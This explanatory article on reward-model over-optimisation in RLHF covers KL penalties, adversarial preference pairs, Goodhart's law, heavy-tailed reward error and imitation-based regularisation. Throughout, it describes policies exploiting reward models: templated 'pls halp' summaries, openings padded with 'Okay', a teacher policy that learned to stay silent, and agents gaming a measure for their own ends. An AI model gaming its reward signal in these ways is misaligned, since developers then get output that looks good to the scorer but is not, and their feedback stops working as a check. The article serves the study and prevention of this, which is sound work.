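# Countering reward-model over-optimisation with adversarial preference data and stronger KL penalties

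## How a reward model comes to reward poor answers, and the two remedies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any answer a single score. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter original.

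If training against a reward model goes on long enough, the reward model's scores keep climbing while the answers get worse. One common remedy is to penalise changes that move the language model far from its starting point. Another is to retrain the reward model on the poor answers it scored too highly.

In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, so developers have largely moved to rewards based on such checks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward models remain valuable for open-ended work such as counselling or fiction, where no program can verify quality and nobody can write a complete checklist for it.

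### From comparisons to a trained policy

A policy is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training starts from a fixed reference policy, usually a model already trained to imitate human-written answers, and has three steps.

First, labellers produce preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gathered about 65,000 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Even careful labels are noisy. The labellers in that study agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

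Next, developers fit the reward model. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then the probability that a labeller prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters to minimise the average over all pairs of

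$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the response that the labeller preferred. Suppose the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The difference is 1, so the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and the loss is 0.31. If the labeller had chosen the other response, the loss would be 1.31, and the pair would push much harder on the scores. (The push on the gap between the scores equals one minus the probability given to the labeller's choice: 0.27 in the first case, 0.73 in the second.) Scores of 102 and 101 would give exactly the same result, since only differences enter the formula. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that human-written summaries averaged 0.

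The last step trains the policy. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Baldo and colleagues, for instance, sample 16 responses per prompt and compare each score with the mean of its group. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and repeat the process, which is called iterated RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues describe this loop but say that most of their comparison data came from the earlier, imitation-trained policies.

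Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's parameters. Raising n selects more strongly for high scores, much as longer training does, so researchers often study the two methods side by side.

### Why training finds the reward model's mistakes

The proxy reward is the score that the policy trains on, and the true reward is the quality that the developers wanted that score to capture. Over-optimisation is training the policy so far that the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Stiennon and colleagues observed this in summaries rated by human labellers. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

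Over-optimisation is different from overfitting, as Lambert points out in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy can score well on fresh prompts too, because the fault is in the reward model. Testing the policy on held-out prompts with the same reward model will therefore not reveal the problem.

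A reward model's scores go wrong because the loss constrains them only on the responses in the preference pairs, and the scores for all other responses are extrapolations. Stiennon and colleagues attributed their reward model's errors to limited capacity and to a small amount of comparison data from a narrow range of summaries. The model did well within that range. The 6.7-billion-parameter version scored original summaries higher than versions with the participants' roles swapped 97% of the time. When people made small improvements to summaries, it scored the improved version higher 83% of the time, against 84% for human evaluators. But when the improvement shortened the summary, the figure was 63%, against 76% for humans. More data of the same sort would have corrected this slowly at best, since doubling the data raised accuracy by only about 1.1%.

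Those percentages are averages over fairly ordinary responses, and a policy moves away from ordinary responses during training. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 responses from the reference policy is an exploit, a poor response that the reward model scores highly. A test set of 1,000 preference pairs would probably contain none, and the reward model would look sound. Best-of-16 samples would include an exploit on about 0.16% of prompts, which is still tolerable. Best-of-10,000 samples would include one on about 63% of prompts, and the exploit would be selected whenever no other response scored higher.

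Reinforcement learning compounds the effect. Once an exploit scores above the average of its group, the update makes it more likely, so it appears more often in the next batch and is reinforced again. In a counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% when the policy was trained on the reward model alone. The word does no harm in one reply, but it was evidently an easy way to raise the score. This can happen without any intent on the policy's part, because selecting high scores also selects scores that are too high. Those occur mostly out of distribution, on responses unlike the ones that labellers compared.

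### Penalising distance, correcting the score

The first remedy leaves the reward model as it is and charges the policy for moving. In place of the score alone, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty: a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's:

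$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the policy gives a response a probability of 1 in 10 and the reference policy gives it 1 in 1,000, the log ratio for that response is $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty lowers its score by 0.23 points. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. It equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 6.6 nats at n = 2,048.

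Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. The penalty splits algebraically into two terms that match these reasons. The first, β times the entropy of the policy, rewards variety, and the second rewards responses to which the reference policy assigns high probability.

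The invented exploit shows what this buys. Let the scores average 0 under the reference policy. Let one response in ten be good, with a score of 3, and give the exploit a score of 5. A policy that produces only good responses, in their old proportions, sits $\ln 10 = 2.3$ nats from the reference. A policy that produces only the exploit sits $\ln 10{,}000 = 9.2$ nats away. With $\beta = 0.05$ the penalised totals are 2.9 for the good policy and 4.5 for the exploit, so training favours the exploit. With $\beta = 0.5$ they are 1.8 and 0.4, and training favours the good responses. (The true optimum is a mixture of all the responses, but the comparison comes out the same way.)

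If the exploit instead appears in one response in 20, the exploiting policy is only 3.0 nats from the reference, and β would have to exceed 2.9 for it to score below the good policy. But once β passes 1.7, both policies' totals are below zero and staying at the reference scores better than either, so no value of β ranks the good policy first. The penalty protects against exploits that are rare under the reference policy, but does little about those nearly as common as good responses, because it depends only on distance from the reference, not on quality.

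KL divergence is also only a rough guide to how much a policy's behaviour has changed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) notes that some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and increase it only slightly.

The other remedy changes $r$ itself. Someone finds an exploit, pairs it with a better response to the same prompt, and adds this adversarial pair to the training data with the exploit as the rejected response. In the example, the reward model scores the exploit 5 and the good response 3, so it gives the correct label a probability of $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$. The loss is 2.1, and its gradient with respect to the score gap is more than three times as large as for the correctly ranked pair worked through earlier. If retraining lowers the exploit's score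 to 1, the exploit loses to the good responses at every value of β.

Adversarial preference data can correct an exploit only after someone has found it. Fresh comparisons on the latest policy will reveal exploits that the policy has already learned, and an automated search can look for others, but some may remain undetected. The KL penalty can be applied without knowing where the reward model's errors are. According to Lambert, it is the main way to control over-optimisation in practice.

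The remedies also interact. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) normally set β to 0.05 but lowered it to 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models (70 billion parameters), which benefited from the weaker penalty, while runs with smaller reward models did not. The paper linked this to earlier findings that better reward models are harder to over-optimise. If adversarial pairs also make a reward model harder to over-optimise, they should likewise allow a weaker penalty, and so more room for real improvement.

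### Four Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law holds roughly that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The distinction is useful here because the two remedies do not address all four equally well.

Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise. If careless labels have added random error to the scores, the top answer out of a thousand is probably good and also lucky. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which the proxy reward $\hat X$ is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. With both normally distributed around zero,

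$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

With equal variances, an answer that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2. An answer that scores 3 has an expected true reward of only 1.5, so this kind of noise alone cannot make the true reward fall. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the overestimate as unavoidable with any inexact measure. A KL penalty limits how much noise the policy selects, but it also limits the gain in true reward. Adversarial pairs can correct particular errors but leave the remaining noise in place.

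Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the preference data, the reward model might wrongly extrapolate that pattern to extremely long answers. Gao and colleagues place out-of-distribution failures in this category and expect it to be the main reason true reward starts to fall. Both remedies suit this problem in principle. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), typical outputs avoid the extremal effect, while optimising too hard produces atypical ones, which is roughly the reason for using a KL penalty. Adversarial pairs add preference data from the region where it was missing.

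The causal kind of over-optimisation occurs when the reward model relies on a correlation that breaks once the policy exploits it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and a policy can then add length without adding information. Adversarial pairs are the natural correction because they can directly counter this mistake by labelling a long, empty answer as worse than a short, informative one. The KL penalty only limits how much the policy can pad its answers, and that limit may be loose because padding is common in ordinary text.

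Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that games the measure for its own ends, such as a policy that writes answers to satisfy the reward model while pursuing another goal. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this. A KL penalty would help if the reference policy rarely behaved that way. Adversarial pairs would correct the reward model for strategies that had been discovered, but a capable agent could adapt to the corrected model. Adversarial pairs need not involve an agent with its own aims. The exploits in them may come from a blind search or an ordinary training run, and will often be cases of extremal or causal Goodhart.

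Neither remedy corrects errors in the labellers' judgements. If labellers favour answers that only appear to do what they want, they will label adversarial pairs the same way, and the reward model will learn their mistake.

### An exploit from 2020

Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy they had deliberately over-optimised against an early version of their reward model, to a KL divergence of about 250. For comparison, best-of-2,048 sampling reaches 6.6. One Reddit post came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, which the human-written summary states in one plain sentence. The policy's summary opens "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???", continues with complaints and ends with "pls". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and the scars on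 someone's arms follow nearly the same template, with a grievance, a failed compromise, the misspelling "thoght" and a closing "pls halp".

The pleas for help may come from a bias that the researchers found in a related reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. They added "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody was asking for advice. The reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time.

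## What can be proved about the KL penalty

For a fixed reward model and a fixed β, the penalised objective has an exact solution. A short formula gives the optimal policy, which training heads towards, so the quality of that policy can be worked out on paper. A real run stops before reaching it, so results about the optimum show which way the optimisation pushes but not where a particular run ends.

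### The policy that training aims at

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. If we put this into the penalised objective, then for any policy $\pi$

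$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the right-hand side is largest only when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short version of this proof and notes that the result was familiar from earlier work on control and statistical inference.

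The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. A reward model's arbitrary zero point does no harm, because $Z$ absorbs any constant added to every score. But doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value such as β = 0.05 is little guide to the strength of a penalty unless one also knows how widely the scores spread.

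Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is good: the reference policy gives it a probability of 0.2, and both its proxy reward and its true reward are 2. B is ordinary, with probability 0.799 and both rewards equal to 1. C is an exploit with probability 0.001, a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of −3. The formula gives these optimal policies:

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL (nats) |
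|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.200 | 0.799 | 0.001 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.289 | 0.700 | 0.011 | 1.34 | 1.25 | 0.04 |
| β = 1 | 0.365 | 0.536 | 0.100 | 1.86 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.033 | 0.906 | 5.59 | −2.56 | 5.99 |
| β = 0.5, C corrected to −3 | 0.649 | 0.351 | 0.000 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0.48 |

As β falls, the proxy reward rises at every step, while the true reward rises slightly and then collapses. β = 2 is about the best penalty for this reward model, and it improves the true reward by only 0.05. A stronger penalty would limit the policy's shift toward A as well as toward C.

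Correcting the reward model's score for C makes β = 0.5 a good choice. The corrected policy is then 0.48 nats from the reference, about as far as the uncorrected policy at β = 1, but its true reward is 1.65 instead of 0.97 because it shifts probability differently.

The formula also shows when an exploit takes over. The odds of C against A are

$$\frac{\pi^*(C)}{\pi^*(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}\; e^{(r(C)-r(A))/\beta},$$

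so C becomes the more common of the two once β drops below $(6-2)/\ln 200 \approx 0.75$. If C were ten times rarer under the reference policy, the threshold would fall only to 0.53, because rarity enters through a logarithm. The exploit's excess score enters in full. A reward model that overrates some responses by enormous amounts can therefore defeat a penalty even when those responses are very rare, and the theorems on heavy tails below turn on this.

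### Reading the penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence for each response, and the optimal policy is the posterior.

If β is 1 and rewards are never positive, $e^{r(y)}$ can be treated as the probability that a yes-or-no variable is "yes" for response $y$. The optimal policy is then the posterior obtained by conditioning the reference policy on "yes". For example, if the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimal policy is the reference policy's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If some rewards are positive, subtracting the highest reward from all of them meets the assumption without changing the posterior.

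In the three-response example at β = 1, the evidence favours C over A by $e^{4}$, or about 55 to 1. This reduces the odds against C from 200 to 1 to 3.7 to 1. Halving β squares the evidence ratio, as if the same observation were counted twice, and the odds become 15 to 1 in favour of C. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a similar description of β, in which a policy with a weak penalty treats the reward almost as absolute truth and a policy with a strong penalty makes a modest update.

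The Bayesian reading explains well how the penalty preserves variety. Korbak and colleagues observe that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward model is perfect. The penalty would therefore be useful even without over-optimisation.

The Bayesian interpretation does much less to justify the penalty as a defence against a wrong reward model, because a Bayesian update on false evidence gives a false conclusion. Korbak and colleagues distinguish training that targets the wrong distribution from training that approximates the right one badly. All the damage in the table is of the first kind, so a better optimiser would reach the bad policy more reliably.

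They acknowledge that they take the reward model as given, offer little guidance on choosing β, and cannot explain why the mean reward in RLHF experiments climbs roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The tails of the reward distribution explain this at least in part.

### How much reward a given distance can buy

The identity used to find the optimal policy also limits every other policy. Because $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ cannot be negative, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \le \beta D + \beta\log Z$ for any positive β, where $D$ is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from the reference policy. (In this argument β is a free number and need not be the coefficient used in training.) Let $\bar r$ be the mean reward under the reference policy. Then

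$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \bar r \;\le\; \beta D + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{(r-\bar r)/\beta}\big].$$

Now assume that the scores of reference responses are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ. Formally, $\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{\lambda(r-\bar r)}] \le \lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ for every λ. The last term is then at most $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. Choosing the β that makes the right-hand side smallest, $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2D}$, gives

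$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \bar r \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2D}.$$

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves this bound and applies it to reinforcement learning and best-of-n. With σ = 1, a policy 2 nats from the reference policy can gain at most 2 points of reward, and a policy 8 nats away can gain at most 4. If the scores are exactly normally distributed, the optimal policy reaches the bound. No training algorithm can exceed it, because the proof does not depend on how the policy was produced.

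For best-of-n, Mroueh also shows that the formula given earlier is in general an upper limit on the divergence, and is exact under stricter conditions, which include continuously distributed scores and no two responses with the same score. Either way, the mean proxy reward at n = 2,048 can rise by at most 3.6 standard deviations.

The same inequality holds for decreases, and for any quantity with sub-Gaussian tails under the reference policy, including the true reward. This is probably the most solid argument for the penalty. If the true reward has a σ of 1 among reference responses, a policy half a nat from the reference cannot be more than 1 point worse on average, however bad the reward model is. But the guarantee weakens quickly, and at 8 nats it permits a fall of 4 standard deviations, which is no protection at all for most purposes.

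Somewhat heavier tails raise the upper bound on the reward gain. For sub-gamma rewards, whose tails lie between the normal and the exponential, Mroueh adds a term proportional to $D$, so the possible gain eventually grows linearly with $D$.

He also derives an upper bound on the gain in true reward, assuming that the proxy increasingly overestimates it as policies drift from the reference. The bound is $\sigma\sqrt{2D} - \delta D'$, where δ measures how fast the overestimate grows and $D'$ is the divergence of the policy that would be optimal for the true reward. If $D$ and $D'$ were equal, then with σ = 1 and δ = 0.5 the bound would rise to 1 at 2 nats and return to zero at 8. This resembles the rise and fall in over-optimisation experiments. However, it is only an upper bound, and it assumes that the overestimate grows, so it describes over-optimisation more than it predicts it.

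### When the error has heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$, as with incomes and earthquake sizes. If the reward has such a distribution under the reference policy, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$ is infinite for every β, so the constant $Z$ and the optimal policy do not exist, and the bound above fails.

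In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, $U = V + X$, and prove six theorems.

Their Theorem 1 concerns distributions of numbers in general. Given any heavy-tailed distribution, any target $M$ and any small ε, there is another distribution less than ε nats away with a mean above $M$. The proof constructs it by picking a high threshold $t$, raising the probability of exceeding $t$ to $c/t$, and scaling down the probabilities below $t$ to make room.

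Suppose the chance that a reference response scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$. At $t = 10{,}000$ that is one in 100 million. Raising it to $10/t$, or one in 1,000, multiplies the probability by 100,000, and the divergence is about

$$0.001 \times \ln(100{,}000) - 0.001 \approx 0.01 \text{ nats}.$$

Each of the favoured responses scores over 10,000, so the mean rises by at least $0.001 \times 10{,}000 = 10$ (about 20 for this distribution). At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the same gain requires a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. A policy can achieve any gain with an arbitrarily small KL divergence if the threshold is high enough.

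The same manoeuvre requires a larger KL divergence when the tail is light. If the chance of exceeding $t$ were $e^{-t}$, raising it to one in 1,000 at $t = 10{,}000$ would take about 10 nats. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, it would take about 50,000 nats. The KL divergence needed for an exploit grows with the logarithm of its rarity, but with a heavy tail the exploit's score grows faster than that logarithm.

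Theorem 2 covers light-tailed quantities. If the KL divergence is bounded, so is the mean, and the change in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does. Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result to language models. A model writes a response one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any distribution over finished texts there is a policy that produces it.

Together, these give what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If the true reward is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no divergence from the reference policy, and a true reward no better than the reference policy's. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an output that the reward model scores extremely highly. These policies stay at the top of the ranking by penalised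 reward whatever the value of β.

This result shows only that such a policy exists, and training might never find it. The average user of the policy would notice nothing, since the true reward returns to its starting level and does not collapse. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with an ordinary penalty, the reward and the divergence would both keep growing, perhaps with some real improvement along the way. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence or adjusts β to hold it at a target. They argue that once rare exploits supply most of the reward under a cap, a policy can gain more reward by giving up quality in ordinary responses to make the exploits more extreme. They support this with a toy model but do not prove it.

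Developers could rule the problem out by clipping the scores so that the reward is bounded, but clipping distorts the goal where real outcomes have heavy tails. The paper's example is a trading agent, which should treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one.

Under Theorem 4, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero if the true reward and the error are both light-tailed, the true reward has no upper limit, and the two are independent. (The formal statement omits independence, but the paper's discussion makes clear that the result needs it.) The reason is easy to see when tails are thin enough for the optimal policy to exist at every β. The policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$. Because $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of $V$, so the policy gets the same true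 reward as it would with a flawless reward model at the same β.

The error still increases the KL divergence needed to reach a given true reward. Suppose the true reward $V$ and the error $X$ are independent and normal with variance 1. At β = 0.5 the average true reward rises by 2 points, as it would with no error, but the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 4 nats instead of 2.

Theorems 5 and 6 replace the KL penalty with a cut-off that accepts only responses scoring above $t$. Under slightly stricter conditions, heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors still lead to different results. If the error is independent and heavy-tailed, the mean true reward of the accepted responses returns to its original level as $t$ grows, because an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error. If the independent error is sufficiently light-tailed, the mean true reward increases without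 limit. Heavy-tailed error is therefore a problem even without a KL penalty. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument: whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

Whether these results matter in practice depends on how real reward models behave. Kwa and colleagues gathered two kinds of evidence on two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a small one based on Pythia 1.4B.

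They first sampled responses and plotted the scores. On 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the small model's scores looked roughly normal. Starling's were harder to interpret, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. On 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, a far more realistic reference policy than random tokens, Starling's scores looked close to normal.

Sampling reveals little about events rarer than one in 16,000, which are the ones that matter in the theorems. So the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. They then calculated how much reward a policy would gain by imitating Llama 99% of the time and producing the best sequence found the other 1%. Llama gave that sequence a log probability of about −1,340, so producing it even 1% of the time results in a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The paper reports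 a reward gain of 0.0257, but the calculation it shows, $0.01 \times (2.2377 - 0.3329)$, gives 0.019. An average Llama score of −0.3329 would give the reported figure, so the paper probably omitted a minus sign. With either figure, selecting Llama's better responses would increase reward far more for the same KL divergence.

This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but not much beyond them. The search covered a tiny part of a space of more than $10^{2000}$ sequences. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not strictly imply them. Both reward models are also small and a few years old. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call for empirical studies of how often heavy tails arise in real applications, which they think could help practitioners anticipate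 where reward hacking will occur.

### When the error depends on quality

If reward models are light-tailed, Theorem 4 seems to imply that over-optimisation will not happen, but it does. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the independence assumption is false. They also allow that better searches might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in OpenAI's experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

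The three-response example fits their explanation. Its scores are bounded, so they can't be heavy-tailed, but the error is zero for A and B and 9 for C, the worst of the three responses.

Requiring errors to average out is not enough either, and a counterexample from the same paper shows why. Let the true reward be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. For mediocre responses, with a true reward between −1 and 1, add a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. Score all other responses perfectly. The reward model is now unbiased at every level of quality, and nothing has a heavy tail. Yet a score above 10 comes from a mediocre response with a probability of about 4 in 10 million, and from a truly excellent one with a probability of less than $10^{-23}$. Selecting for ever higher scores selects mediocre responses with lucky errors. (The paper gives the limiting true reward as 0. For these distributions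 it should be 1, the top of the mediocre band, since responses there need slightly less luck. The point stands, because the true reward ought to have grown without limit.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi study dependence more systematically. In their first case the goal $G$ and the error ξ are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. As the threshold $m$ on the proxy rises, the mean of the goal approaches

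$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m.$$

They assume that the goal varies more than the error does ($a > b$), which makes the coefficient positive, so the goal keeps improving whatever the covariance. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law, because the correlation between proxy and goal fades among the top scorers while the goal still rises. The formula also implies that if $c$ were so negative that $a + c$ fell below zero, the goal would get worse from the start, and the proxy would be obviously useless. Jointly normal errors can therefore give a proxy that always helps or one that always hurts, but not one that helps at first and hurts later. For over-optimisation to occur with light tails, the relationship between error and quality has to change during optimisation, as it does when a policy leaves the region that labellers compared.

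Their other case combines a heavy-tailed error with dependence. The goal is never negative and averages 1, and the largest errors tend to fall on the responses where the goal is lowest. Selecting for the proxy then drives the goal towards zero, its minimum, whereas with an independent error the goal would return to its average. When the tail is proportional to $1/t^3$, the mean of the goal shrinks roughly as $1/m^2$. Surprisingly, a lighter tail within this family makes the decline faster. The authors do not claim that this constructed example is typical, but it shows that the outcome depends on which responses the errors fall on as well as on the weight of the tail.

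### When the reference policy is an imitation

All the results so far assume that staying close to the reference policy is safe. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question this assumption in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. People may trust the humans who wrote the training text, at least to avoid certain bad outcomes. But the reference policy is only a model of those humans, so a policy that stays close to it may not be close to the humans themselves.

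The basic problem is that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to an imitator that is close to humans and still be far from the humans. Suppose the humans never take some action, while the imitator takes it with probability 1%. The humans' KL divergence from the imitator is then only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the humans. Even a policy that always takes the action is only 4.6 nats from the imitator.

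In an unfamiliar situation, a model trained to imitate humans cannot predict with certainty what they would do, so it must assign some probability to actions they would never take. Reinforcement learning can then amplify whichever of those actions earns the most reward.

Cohen and colleagues make this exact for an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. Each hypothesis about how the humans behave has a variant that predicts the same behaviour until some event $E$ occurs and reward maximisation afterwards. The variant's program is longer by a fixed number of bits, Δ, which depends mainly on how simple $E$ and the reward function are. If $E$ has never happened before, both hypotheses fit the past data equally well, so the imitator must keep at least $2^{-\Delta}$ as much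 weight on the variants as on the originals. The lower weight on the variants adds to the KL divergence only once for a policy that switches to reward maximisation after $E$. If Δ were 20 bits, the divergence would be at most 14 nats, however long the policy then went on maximising.

More training data barely helps. The simplest unprecedented event becomes more complex as data accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

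The argument can be questioned on several points. Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, and a real language model resembles it loosely at best. The argument also assumes that the policy is capable enough to find the reward-maximising behaviour. The conclusion is alarming only if near-maximal reward is bad, a premise the authors take from earlier theoretical work. They do not conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure, and they show that one common alternative, total variation distance, does worse (other distance measures come up again with the training experiments).

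They also ran an experiment in which the language model Mixtral-8x7B played a student in a conversation and a policy built on the same model played the teacher. The teacher's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as rated by a small sentiment classifier. Instead of using a penalty, they built the policy so that its total divergence over a 256-token episode could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

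With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies earned a neutral reward of 0.5. The policy used most of its budget on the first few empty messages. Further silence added little KL divergence, because a language model gives a higher probability to empty lines after it has just seen several. The 10-nat policy also moved towards silence, but less successfully. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the untrained teacher's transcripts to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time.

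A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the imitator produces once in 22,000 samples. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy was within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the people the imitator copied. When they made the episodes longer on the same budget, silences were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token fell. They advise developers to monitor the total divergence over a response instead of the average per token.

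The failure was mild, and the experiment had only seven runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the policy had learned too little. The experiment still supports the central step of the argument, that a policy can incur a KL penalty once to enter a simple pattern and then stay there with little further penalty. The researchers acknowledge that it does not test whether reward-maximising behaviour in general is simple enough for the theorem to matter.

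Their proposed fix is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis about the humans that is still reasonably plausible. With the remaining probability, it asks a human for help. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the humans do, so any policy within $b$ nats of the imitator is also within $b$ nats of the humans. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at the scale of a language model. The authors suggest that an ensemble might be a step towards one, but would not rely on it where the stakes are catastrophic.

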